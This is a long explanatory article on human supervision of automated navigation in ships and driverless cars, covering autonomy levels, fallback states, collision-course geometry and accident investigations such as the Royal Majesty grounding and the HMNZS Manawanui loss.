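# Human oversight of automated navigation, and whether ships and cars can handle unforeseen problems alone

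## How ships and cars steer themselves and where people stay involved

Automated navigation uses sensors and software to steer a vehicle along a route and keep it clear of traffic, land and obstacles. For about a century, ships have had autopilots that hold a heading. Newer systems also monitor the surroundings and determine when to turn or slow down. Cars have developed similarly, from cruise control to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. With most of these systems, a person at the wheel, on the bridge or in an office ashore still has some duty, often to notice what the automation has missed.

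Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, but crewless ships are still unusual. *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations (UN) agency for shipping, describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with more on trial. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits the Zhi Fei, one of the better-known examples, with the first fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. The IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. A month later, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

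### From sensor to rudder and wheel

A ship that steers itself must first determine its position. Satellite positioning provides its latitude and longitude, and successive fixes give its course and speed over the ground. A gyrocompass measures the heading, the direction the bow points, which differs from the course whenever wind or current pushes the ship sideways. Software plots the ship's position on an electronic chart, a database of depths, coastlines, buoys and channel limits. The chart is the main source of warning about shallow water ahead, because an ordinary echo sounder measures depth only under the hull.

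Ships detect other craft with radar, the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and cameras. Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the distance and bearing of whatever reflects them. It works in the dark and picks up vessels that transmit nothing, but an echo doesn't identify the vessel. AIS depends on the other ship carrying a transponder that broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed. Many small boats have no transponder, and a false AIS position can look like a true one. IMO expects rules for an alternative system to enter into force in January 2028, with authentication added to make such forgery harder. Cameras show what an object looks like, which radar and AIS cannot do.

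The software then has to determine which signals belong to the same object. *NavEYE* (2026) presents one such system, which first matches AIS reports to radar echoes, accepting a pair only if it satisfies several constraints at once, and merges each pair into a single estimate. It then links that estimate to a shape in the camera image. Repeated estimates form a track, which shows where an object is, how it is moving and where it will probably be in a few minutes. A wrong match can put a ship in the wrong place or make one ship appear as two, and the later steps have no independent way to detect the error.

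Planning software compares the tracks with the intended route and with the collision regulations, the international rules on which vessel gives way. If two paths come too close, it picks a new course or speed, and the autopilot turns that into rudder angles. On a conventional ship, an officer does the planning and the autopilot only follows, holding its heading even if there is a rock ahead, unless someone changes it. The full chain exists outside the laboratory. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) cites 2023 field experiments by Han and colleagues that demonstrated fully unmanned operation in complex coastal traffic.

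A driverless car goes through the same steps with different instruments and much less time. Cameras pick out lane markings, signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance and closing speed, and works better than cameras in fog. Many driverless cars also carry a detailed, pre-made map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and compare it with sensor readings to find their exact position. Manufacturers disagree about how many of these tools a car needs. The software groups the readings into objects, labels them as pedestrians, cyclists or lorries, predicts how they will move over the next few seconds, chooses a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

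ISO and SAE International (2021) set out the standard vocabulary for driving automation in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. They call the work of driving in traffic the "dynamic driving task". It covers steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination.

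In both ships and cars, the planner uses only the information that earlier steps supply. If the detector misses an object or mislabels it, the planner can work flawlessly and still produce a plan that doesn't fit the real scene. Most of the human roles exist because such errors can happen.

### Where the person sits

Writers on automation often describe these roles in terms of the control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the vehicle cannot act without their decision, as with a helmsman or an ordinary driver. A person *on the loop* watches the vehicle act by itself and can step in. Here, "supervisor" means someone on the loop, whether aboard or far away.

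A person working far from a ship can be either in the loop or on the loop. A remote operations centre is a place ashore from which people monitor ships and can take control of them. An operator there is in the loop when steering a ship by joystick and on the loop when watching it follow its own plan.

*Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) uses Rødseth's 2017 eight-level scale of autonomy for ships, which runs from direct control by the bridge crew to a ship with no crew and no supervision. The ISO and SAE scale for cars runs from 0 to 5. The two scales can be compared only roughly.

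| What the person does | Ship level (1–8) | Car level (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Steers, with or without assistance | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Supervises continuously on board | 3 | 2 |
| Stands by to take over | 4, with supervision from shore | 3 |
| Steers or supervises from a distance | 5–7 | No separate level |
| Has no part in the driving | 8 | 4–5 |

Veitch and colleagues describe a level 7 plan for uncrewed ships. The software navigates until it meets a problem it cannot solve, then shifts to a fail-safe state until operators ashore resolve the problem and hand back control. Their design assigns one operator to each ship, with several ships per operator as a later goal. Veitch and colleagues regard people as the part of the system that adapts to unexpected events, but they also cite risk researchers who predict that the most consequential accidents will start in the interaction between people and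 automation.

Driverless cars can also use remote assistance, which ships mostly lack. A person answers a query from the car or suggests a path, while the car keeps doing the driving. Waymo's taxis use this system. The helper might confirm that a lane is closed and then move on to another car. Because nobody has to watch the car between queries, remote assistance depends on the car detecting when it needs help.

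For the public, the most important distinction on the road is between driver assistance and driverless operation. A car with driver assistance (levels 1 and 2) may steer and brake for an hour at a stretch, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. Under the rules on driver control assistance published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, such systems support the driver but do not replace them; only an automated driving system, level 3 or above, may let the driver disengage. At level 3, somebody must still be ready to resume driving on request. In driverless operation, the car is empty or carries only passengers, who have no duty to take over.

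These levels describe what a design requires of people, which may differ from what people do. ISO and SAE state that a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. Similarly, under the new code, a ship's master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from an office ashore.

### Limits, fallbacks and safe states

An automated function's **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as place, weather, traffic and speed. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. ISO and SAE give the example of a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving in dense motorway traffic but needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. At sea, the domain might set a maximum wind speed and wave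 height, so an automatic docking function would be outside its domain in a gale.

Ships need a second, wider boundary because they combine many functions. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* gives each function its own operational design domain and the whole ship an "operational envelope", a description of what it can and cannot do. If the docking function becomes unavailable but the ship can safely continue without it, the ship is in a "degraded state". It needs a fallback when it leaves the envelope.

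A **fallback** is what the system does by itself when it can no longer carry out its normal task. ISO and SAE also use the word for a driver taking over. In their example, a driverless car in a city centre has a serious system failure, so it turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. IMO gives the example of a ship that loses communications after a security incident. The ship should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay in it until a secure link is restored. The designers must define that response beforehand, and it must be testable.

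The **minimal risk condition** is the stable state that a fallback aims for, which on the road means a stop. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, lists the usual reasons for one: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, departure from the operational design domain, or a driver who does not respond to a request to take over. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows for a stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop in lane. Other vehicles can still hit a car that has stopped in a live lane. The UN regulation's term, as a draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows, is "mitigated risk condition", a weaker claim than "minimal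 risk".

The nearest equivalent to a parked car is a ship holding position, at anchor or on its thrusters, but this state is harder to reach and keep. A large ship needs a long distance to lose its speed, and once its engines stop it drifts with the wind and current, possibly towards the rocks it was trying to avoid. The IMO code therefore allows a ship in a fallback state to continue at reduced performance rather than stop. Under the code, the fallback state should carry no intolerable risk, and the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time if the risk assessment calls for it.

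### Three things people call "unexpected"

A failed sensor, a dark traffic light and a burning boat beside the channel pose very different problems for a designer, though people would ordinarily call all three unexpected.

A failed sensor is a **planned-for fault**. Engineers know that cameras and radars break, though not when, so they fit spares and program the response in advance. In one ISO and SAE example, a radar fails in a level 3 car. The car prompts the person to take over, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while that person gets ready. In another, a camera fails in a level 1 lane-keeping feature, which displays a message and switches itself off, so the driver has to steer at once. For ships, IMO asks for redundant sub-systems and for precautions against foreseeable events that affect several systems together. A sensor that keeps giving plausible but false readings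 is harder to detect, because a check that looks only for a missing signal will not find it.

When a junction loses power and its traffic lights go dark, a working car faces a **rare but listed situation**. Designers can prepare for it because traffic law already covers it (in many places, drivers must treat the junction as an all-way stop). They can train the software on pictures of unlit signals and use a map that shows where the lights should be. The car may still fail to recognise the situation, or apply the rule badly when human drivers are waving each other through. Because the situation is known, the company can test the car on it as often as it likes.

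An **unforeseen event** is a situation for which the designers wrote no rule and supplied no training examples. Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is coming up a channel and a motorboat is on fire just outside the buoys. The radar shows an ordinary echo, and the boat has no AIS transponder. The camera software may label it "boat" or lose it in the smoke. The collision-avoidance software takes no action because the boat is clear of the planned track. An officer on the bridge would think of people in the water, rescue craft arriving from any direction and fuel that might explode. The officer would slow down, call the coastguard and prepare to help.

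This case is difficult because the ship is operating normally by every measure it has. Its sensors work, the wind and waves are within limits, and it is in waters its approval covers. IMO asks that each automated system be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, and the fallback states in the code address failures or conditions "identified at the design stage". The fire crosses none of the written limits, so no fallback starts. The code does call for risk assessments to consider systemic hazards, and its definition of a systemic failure includes unforeseen interactions between parts of a system. It also calls for crews and remote operators to be able and prepared to take over at all times, because operation without any human interaction "has limitations".

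Whether an event is unforeseen depends on the system's design as much as on the event. If a developer collects footage of boat fires and writes a rule for them, a burning boat becomes a foreseen problem, like a dark traffic light, but only for that developer's ships. There will still be other events that nobody planned for.

This leaves two questions. Can people whose main job is to watch the machine catch what it misses in time to act? And can the machine detect an unforeseen problem and get to safety without human help?

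## How people and instruments detect a collision course or shallow water

A supervisor can catch what the automation misses only by detecting the danger independently. At sea, the danger is usually another vessel on a collision course or water too shallow for the hull. Mariners could detect both long before radar, and much modern bridge equipment does the same geometry faster. Drivers also use some of that geometry, mostly without knowing it.

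### The steady bearing

The collision regulations, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, require every vessel to keep a "proper look-out by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" at all times (Rule 5). The crew must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, or whenever they are in doubt (Rule 7).

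A bearing is the direction of an object in degrees clockwise from north, so a ship to the east bears 090°. The lookout takes a compass bearing of the other vessel, then another a few minutes later. If the bearing is the same and the distance is falling, the two vessels will collide unless one of them turns or changes speed. The distance matters because a ship travelling alongside at the same speed also keeps a steady bearing but never gets closer.

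*The risk of pedestrian collisions with peripheral visual field loss*, a study of people with damaged side vision, explains why two walkers on a collision course each keep seeing the other at the same angle. The walkers and the point where they would collide form a triangle. If both keep a constant speed and direction, the triangle shrinks but its angles don't change. The same is true of ships.

The rule uses a compass bearing because the angle from the bow is unreliable. Waves swing a ship's bow from side to side, so a vessel that a lookout has lined up with a window frame will seem to move even when its compass bearing is constant.

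### Calculating the closest point of approach

The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two craft will reach if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. To calculate them, put own ship at the centre of the picture. Let r be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its relative velocity, which is the target's velocity minus own ship's. After time t the target will be at r + vt, and the square of its distance will be:

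|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

Here r·v is the dot product: multiply the two eastward components together, do the same with the northward ones, and add the results. The distance is smallest when this expression stops falling and is about to rise, which is when 2(r·v) + 2t|v|² = 0. Therefore:

TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the vessels have already passed their closest point. If their relative velocity, v, is zero, the distance between them never changes and there is no single closest point.

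Suppose own ship is going north at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour), and a target 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045° is going west at the same speed. With the eastward component first, the target's position relative to own ship, r, is (4.24, 4.24) miles, and its relative velocity, v, is (−15, −15) knots. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is −(r·v)/|v|² = 127.3/450 = 0.283 hours, or 17 minutes. In that time the target moves 4.24 miles west and 4.24 miles south relative to own ship, so the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) is zero and the ships collide.

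If the target is doing only 12 knots, v becomes (−12, −15). TCPA is just under 19 minutes, CPA is 0.66 miles, and the target crosses behind own ship. The two cases look alike from the bridge for a long time.

| Minutes elapsed | Target at 15 knots (collision) | Target at 12 knots (passes clear) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 045°, 6.0 miles | 045°, 6.0 miles |
| 6 | 045°, 3.9 miles | 048°, 4.1 miles |
| 12 | 045°, 1.8 miles | 056°, 2.2 miles |
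| 15 | 045°, 0.7 miles | 068°, 1.3 miles |
| 17 | Collision | 090°, 0.8 miles |

The bearing of the slower ship shifts by only about a third of a degree in the first minute and by 3°, about the width of two fingers at arm's length, in the first six. The supervisor therefore can't tell a collision course from a safe pass by glancing out of the window, and has to take two careful bearings several minutes apart before deciding whether to act. By the twelfth minute the difference is easy to see, but on the collision course only five minutes are left, and a large ship needs much of that to turn.

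Officers used to draw this geometry by hand on a printed plotting sheet called a manoeuvring board. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency's *Radar Navigation and Maneuvering Board Manual* (2001) covers both that method and radar. On most large ships, an automatic radar plotting aid now follows each echo and continuously updates its CPA and TCPA. The aid needs several antenna sweeps to work out how a target is moving, and, according to the training site Cult of Sea, its first figures may be inaccurate. Radar trackers can also swap two targets, so that one ship's course and speed appear against another ship's echo.

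### When a changing bearing is not safe

A changing bearing doesn't guarantee a safe pass. Rule 7 makes an exception for very large ships, for tows and for any vessel at close range, because the calculation above treats each vessel as a point. A lookout may see the bearing of a tanker's bridge, near the stern, change steadily while the bow, at least 200 metres further forward, is still on course to hit. Similarly, a barge under tow may still be on a collision course even if the tug will pass clear.

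Planning software can account for the size of ships. *Motion Plan of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships by Dynamic Programming* describes a method that draws a circle around each ship, then shrinks own ship to a point and adds its radius to the other ship's circle. If the line of relative motion touches the enlarged circle, the ships may collide. For two ships 300 metres long, with circles just big enough to contain them, any CPA below 300 metres would count as a possible collision.

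The other exception is a target that turns, because past bearings show only how the two vessels have already moved. In the example, the 12-knot ship looks safe after six minutes because its bearing has begun to shift. If it then turns 26° to the right, its new course leads to a collision about 17 minutes later. The lookout has to take fresh bearings after the turn, and a radar tracker also takes time to recalculate.

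### Judging approach by eye

*Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* describes the sailors' rule as the basis of a widely used model of how people avoid obstacles and intercept moving targets. The other main cue is looming, the growth of an object's apparent size as it gets closer. *Enhancing collision prediction in older adults via perceptual training in virtual reality* (Sato and Higuchi, 2025) identifies both cues as important and reports that sensitivity to them declines with age.

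*Measuring Pedestrian Collision Detection With Peripheral Field Loss* compared these cues with the judgements of people with normal vision in a virtual scene. Departure from a constant bearing accounted for about 56% of the variation in whether they perceived a collision, and a measure that also used the other pedestrian's apparent width accounted for about 68%. These correlations don't prove which cues people used, but they suggest that people consider the other pedestrian's size as well as direction.

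People are good at detecting a collision course at walking distances. In another virtual-reality experiment, reported in *Pedestrian Collision Detection and Avoidance in Cerebral Visual Impairment During Unrestricted Walking*, participants without cerebral visual impairment detected 95.6% of the pedestrians on a collision course, taking 2.4 seconds on average.

A collision course is much harder to see by eye when ships are several miles apart. Apparent size doubles each time the distance halves, so most of the growth comes at the end. In the 17-minute collision example, the other ship looks only about 6% bigger after the first minute and takes eight and a half minutes to double in size. It also doubles between two minutes and one minute before impact, when a large ship may have no room left to turn.

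Looming can also be too slow to notice on the road. Wann (2024), in *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, regards looming as the main signal that alerts drivers, but gives the example of a driver in a queue who doesn't realise the handbrake is off and the car is creeping forward. People are also poor at judging distance, partly because the depth information from having two eyes falls off rapidly beyond about 10 metres.

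Researchers long assumed that people notice an approaching object once its image grows faster than a fixed rate, and courts have heard this assumption in crash cases. Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, tested it with 22 people. Each participant watched an image of the back of a car, sized as if it were 20 or 40 metres away, and pressed a key when it seemed to come closer. The image grew as it would if the car ahead were braking gently.

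When the car's image grew slowly, people responded at a lower rate of growth, but only after watching for longer. The results fit a model in which the brain adds up small signs of growth until the total is large enough to trigger a response. If that model is right, a supervisor who keeps looking away may lose some of the watching time needed to detect a slow approach. The experiment did not test this directly. Its participants were staring at the car and waiting for it to move, so they probably performed about as well as a driver could.

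Practice may help a little. Sato and Higuchi gave 20 older adults an hour of training in virtual reality. Those who practised estimating when an approaching object would arrive became better at intercepting a moving target than those who only repeated the interception task. Their decisions about when to cross a virtual road did not improve significantly.

In a car, the steady bearing can also keep the other vehicle hidden behind the pillar beside the windscreen, because both stay at a fixed angle from the driver's point of view. According to *The illusion of absence*, a review of how people perceive the space behind an obstacle, the pillar on the driver's side hides 7.3° of the view on average, enough to cover a car 4.5 metres long at any distance beyond about 35 metres. When two cars approach a right-angle junction at equal speeds, each driver sees the other car at 45°, and the typical pillar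 is at about 46°, so it can hide the other car until just before impact. The pillar can still cover the other car when the speeds differ, over a range of speed ratios that spans a factor of about 1.3.

The review also suggests that drivers may perceive the space behind a narrow pillar as empty, and so feel no need to lean forward and check. Laboratory experiments support the illusion, but its role in road accidents is still a hypothesis. Frames between the windows of a ship's bridge can hide a small boat in a similar way, which is one reason for a lookout to move around.

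### Detecting shallow water

A rock or sandbank has no changing bearing to measure unless somebody can see it, so the crew has to calculate the danger from a chart. The basic sum is:

Clearance under the keel = charted depth + height of tide − draught

Charted depth is the depth below a reference level close to the lowest tide, and draught is how far the hull extends below the waterline. When the tide is 2.5 metres above the reference level, a ship with a draught of 9 metres has 1.5 metres to spare over a bank with a charted depth of 8 metres. If the tide is only 0.5 metres above that level, the ship runs aground. Officers also leave a margin for waves and for squat, the tendency of a ship to sit lower when moving fast through shallow water. Rule 6, on safe speed, requires every vessel to consider its draught and the available depth, among other factors.

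For shallow water, the equivalent of TCPA is the time until the ship reaches water that is too shallow for it. At 15 knots a ship covers about 460 metres a minute, so a bank 2 nautical miles ahead is eight minutes away. An electronic chart can project the ship's track forward and sound an alarm if the track crosses a depth limit set by the officer, but the alarm depends on the ship's displayed position being correct.

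An echo sounder measures the depth of water under a ship by sending a pulse of sound to the seabed and timing the echo. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo from 20 metres down returns in about 27 thousandths of a second. Falling readings give some warning of shallow water ahead if the seabed slopes gently, but there may be no warning of a steep rock, because the water under the ship stays deep until the bow hits.

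After allowing for the tide and the sounder's position on the hull, the officer can also compare the measured depth with the depth on the chart. If the chart shows 50 metres and the sounder measures 20, either the ship's position or the chart is wrong. The officer should slow down without waiting to find out which.

Near a coast, the officer can also check the ship's position by radar. The officer measures the distance to a headland, draws an arc of that radius on the chart, and does the same for one or two other landmarks. The ship is where the arcs cross. According to the military radar manual *TM 11-5840-360-14-1-1*, distances may give a more accurate position than radar bearings, because the width of the radar beam blurs direction. At 6 miles, a one-degree error in bearing moves the calculated position by almost 200 metres.

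Comparing sources of position information is useful only if the sources are independent. A ship's electronic chart, its AIS broadcast and the positions it receives from other ships' AIS may all depend on satellite navigation, so a false satellite signal can make several displays show the same wrong position. Radar distances to land, measured depth and compass bearings of a lighthouse don't depend on satellites. Neither does dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading, speed and time, although its errors grow with every hour. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its officers had trusted a wrong position for more than a day. Software can make these comparisons automatically if its designers have connected it to independent sources.

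### What the instruments miss

Each instrument measures one kind of signal and misses dangers that don't produce it.

| Instrument | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|
| Radar | Low fibreglass or wooden boats, boats in wave troughs, objects behind land, small echoes lost among reflections from waves (sea clutter) |
| AIS | Vessels with no transponder or with one switched off; false or mistaken data |
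| Satellite positioning | Jamming can remove the position; false signals can replace it with a plausible wrong one |
| Electronic chart | Rocks that old surveys missed, sandbanks that have moved |
| Echo sounder | Anything ahead of the ship |
| Camera | Objects in fog, darkness or glare, or behind salt on the lens |

Small boats are hard to detect by radar, partly because fibreglass and wood reflect radio waves poorly and the boats sit low in the water. An officer who turns up the radar's clutter filter to remove echoes from waves may also remove the echo from a small boat. Rule 6 requires vessels using radar to allow for the possibility of missing small boats when they choose a speed. Small boats are also the least likely to appear on AIS, because the international requirement to carry it applies mainly to passenger ships and to ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages.

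An electronic chart can look equally precise everywhere, even where its depths come from very old surveys. Before echo sounders, surveyors lowered a weighted line from a boat and recorded the depth at separate points, so they could miss a narrow rock between two points. Charts carry notes on the age and quality of the survey, but an officer has to look for them.

A person on the bridge can use evidence that these instruments do not interpret. At night, a ship shows a red light on its left side, a green one on its right and white lights on its masts. An observer who sees both the red and green lights is ahead of the ship. By day, the visible part of the hull shows the ship's aspect, the angle from which the observer sees it. A change in aspect can reveal a turn before the radar tracker has worked out the new course.

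Other signals show what a vessel is doing. Two red lights, one above the other, mean that a ship cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, and a blue-and-white flag may mean that divers are in the water. The officer can learn by radio that a ship's steering has failed even though its radar echo looks normal.

A pale or brown patch of water may mark a shoal, and breaking waves may reveal a reef that is missing from the chart.

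Drivers use similar evidence. Wann describes an attentive driver noticing that a child at the kerb has let go of a parent's hand while the parent is on the phone. The child may be standing still, so neither bearing nor looming gives any warning, but the driver slows and prepares to brake.

### The Winslow Griesser collision

These methods work only if somebody uses them. On 8 August 2022, the US Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser hit a 23-foot fishing boat, the Desakata, about 4 miles off Puerto Rico. The collision killed one of the two brothers on the boat and seriously injured the other. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023), describes a clear example of a steady bearing.

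The cutter was heading roughly west at 29 knots with the autopilot holding its heading. The Desakata was going north at about 5 knots, trailing fishing lines. At those speeds, on courses at right angles, the boat would have stayed about 10° off the cutter's bow throughout the approach. A camera on the cutter's mast first captured the boat at about that angle, 19 seconds before impact. At their closing speed, the vessels were then less than 300 metres apart. The camera's lens was crusted with salt, and the boat seemed to vanish and reappear among the waves.

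A passenger on an airliner approaching San Juan had watched the boat and the cutter for about five minutes. He told investigators it was as if they were on a collision course the whole time "and didn't know it". Five minutes before impact, the boat was about two and a half miles from the cutter. From the bridge it would have looked less than a fifth as wide as the full Moon, and its white canopy could have passed for a breaking wave. The NTSB still concluded that watchkeepers constantly scanning the sea had a reasonable chance of seeing it. It estimated that, ignoring the waves, the hull could have been visible for about nine minutes on a clear day.

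Five people were on the bridge, two of them formally on watch. The officer in charge was explaining the equipment to a visiting engineer, and the other watchkeeper was doing administrative work at the back of the bridge. At one point in the minutes before the collision, the commanding officer was adjusting the planned route. Nobody was assigned only to keep a lookout, and an off-duty crew member told investigators that "the lookout is mainly everybody's job". On the Desakata, one brother was reaching for bait and the other was talking to him at the controls. Neither saw nor heard the cutter.

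The electronic aids didn't make up for this. The cutter had turned off its AIS transmitter after leaving harbour, as it normally did because of its law-enforcement work. The boat had no AIS, no radar and no radar reflector (a metal device that strengthens a vessel's echo). Nobody knows whether the boat appeared on either of the cutter's two radars, because the cutter carried no voyage data recorder and the commanding officer and both watchkeepers declined to be interviewed. The radars may have missed the low fibreglass hull in 6-foot seas, or shown an echo that nobody noticed.

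The bridge team learned of the collision only when a crew member taking a break outside saw wreckage drifting past. The NTSB found that the probable cause was both crews' failure to keep a proper lookout. It also found that the cutter's officers had not done enough to stay aware of their surroundings at such a high speed. A transponder on the Desakata would have made the cutter's watchkeepers more likely to know about the boat, but only if they had been monitoring the radar or AIS.

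## Accident reports from ships and cars with a person aboard

On the Winslow Griesser, the autopilot held its heading as intended and the crew failed to keep a lookout. A supervisor has a harder job when the automation itself goes wrong, because the display may show a safe passage while the ship is heading for a shoal. The supervisor then has to notice the danger and stop trusting the display. Investigators have reconstructed several cases, some almost second by second, in which people didn't do this in time.

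### A wrong position that every check confirmed

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The weather was clear. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

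The day before, 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the antenna cable of the satellite receiver had come loose at its connection. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the Royal Majesty off its track at an average of half a knot, or about 15 metres a minute. After roughly 34 hours the ship was 17 miles off its track, although its path differed from the planned one by less than 2° on average.

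Two manufacturers had planned for the loss of satellite signals, but in incompatible ways. Raytheon, which made the receiver, programmed it to mark its positions as invalid during dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not program it to read that mark, because the company assumed that a receiver without satellites would send blank data or a position that stopped changing. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the receiver's positions as if they came from satellites.

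As a cross-check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres away. After the cable came loose, however, the receiver was doing the same calculation from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed almost exactly even though both were wrong.

The ship also carried an independent system, Loran-C, which worked out positions from radio transmitters on land. It showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them. Even a crude comparison would have revealed the error. Near Bermuda the two systems could normally differ by up to a mile, so a designer might have set an alarm for differences over 2 miles. At half a knot, the drift would have set it off within about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

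The crew's checks had the same weakness as the autopilot's. An officer plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, but copied it from the satellite receiver. The captain found that these plots agreed with the map on the radar display, which used the same receiver. The chief officer testified that he compared the receiver with Loran-C twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C fault and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

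The receiver signaled its change of mode with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch's, and the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type. The officers knew what the letters meant, but the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where they kept watch. The installer had not used its connection for a louder external alarm. A logging device at the back of the bridge recorded a speed of 12.7 knots and courses of 197° and 000° for the rest of the voyage, while the ship was heading about 336°.

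Much better evidence was available outside the windows on the last evening.

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar echo appeared where the chief officer expected the "BA" buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare hid the object itself. | He took it for the BA buoy. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from BA. |
| 20:30 | A lookout saw a yellow light to port. | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. |
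| Soon afterwards | Both lookouts saw high red lights to port, on radio towers on Nantucket. Ships in the traffic lanes cannot usually see them. | The second officer again did nothing. Nobody told the captain when he came to the bridge. |
| 20:42–20:46 | Two fishing boats called a "cruise boat" by radio. | Nobody on the Royal Majesty answered the calls. |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy, "BB", had not appeared by eye or on radar. | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it. |
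| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. | The ship went straight through it. |
| 22:20 | The ship swerved and heeled. | The second officer took over the steering. The ship grounded at 22:25. |

The lookouts and the fishermen who noticed that something was odd were not working from the map display, but the second officer was. He later testified that he reported seeing the buoy, which he had not found, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". On earlier trips he had found these buoys both by eye and by radar, so failing to find one was unusual. He had been on the ship for less than six weeks, and it was his first with an integrated bridge system.

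One of the fishing crews had watched the ship on radar for half an hour. The two crews agreed in Portuguese that it was "very wrong" to be there. In English, they called the cruise boat and gave its position but did not mention any danger. An unidentified speaker interrupted to ask them to leave the distress channel. The position the crews gave was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, so he had no reason to think the call was for him. The NTSB judged it reasonable that he did not respond.

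The crew could easily have found the ship's true position once somebody doubted the display. The second officer had reduced the range of the only radar in use from 12 miles to 6. When the ship swerved, the captain ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning at the crew's normal 3-metre limit, but someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting, which made it useless.

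The NTSB found that the probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the cues, poor training, and poor design of the bridge system. It described the officers as "sailing the map display". The captain had repeatedly asked about the buoys, which was a sensible check, but it depended on officers who trusted the same display he did.

### An autopilot that the crew didn't know was on

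The officers of the Royal Majesty didn't know anything was wrong. On HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, the officer of the watch noticed a problem within about a minute but misidentified it.

The Manawanui was mapping the seabed beside a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024. It steered with azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push in different directions. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs the last minutes from the ship's voyage data recorder. Twice in nine minutes, the ship had turned under manual control and then gone back to autopilot. At 18:14:47, while it was heading towards the reef at about 6 knots, the officer of the watch tried to turn right again, but the autopilot was still on, so the thrusters did not follow his controls and the ship kept its heading.

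The officer applied more angle and more power. At 18:15:57 he told the officer supervising him that he had "no steering to starboard". They discussed the bow thruster and then tried full power astern. The recorder shows the power rising to 100% while both main thrusters were still pushing the ship forward, so the officer was speeding the ship up when he thought he was stopping it. It hit the reef at about 10.7 knots at 18:17:59, just over three minutes after he first tried to turn.

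The autopilot had worked correctly and held its set heading. The navy's chief, Garin Golding, said the crew had mistaken the problem for a "thruster control failure", DW reported. Even that diagnosis should have led them to take the ship out of autopilot, which is the first step in the navy's procedure for a failed thruster. Nobody did so until 18:27:40, almost ten minutes after the first impact. The thrusters soon responded, and the recording picked up the words "it was in auto and I didn't realise". The takeover time was nearly 13 minutes, counted from the first failed turn.

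There was evidence against the crew's diagnosis. The thrusters' actual angles did not match the ordered ones, and the ship was gaining speed even though its controls were set to full astern. The electronic chart sounded an alarm 2 minutes and 39 seconds before impact, but nobody on the recording commented on it.

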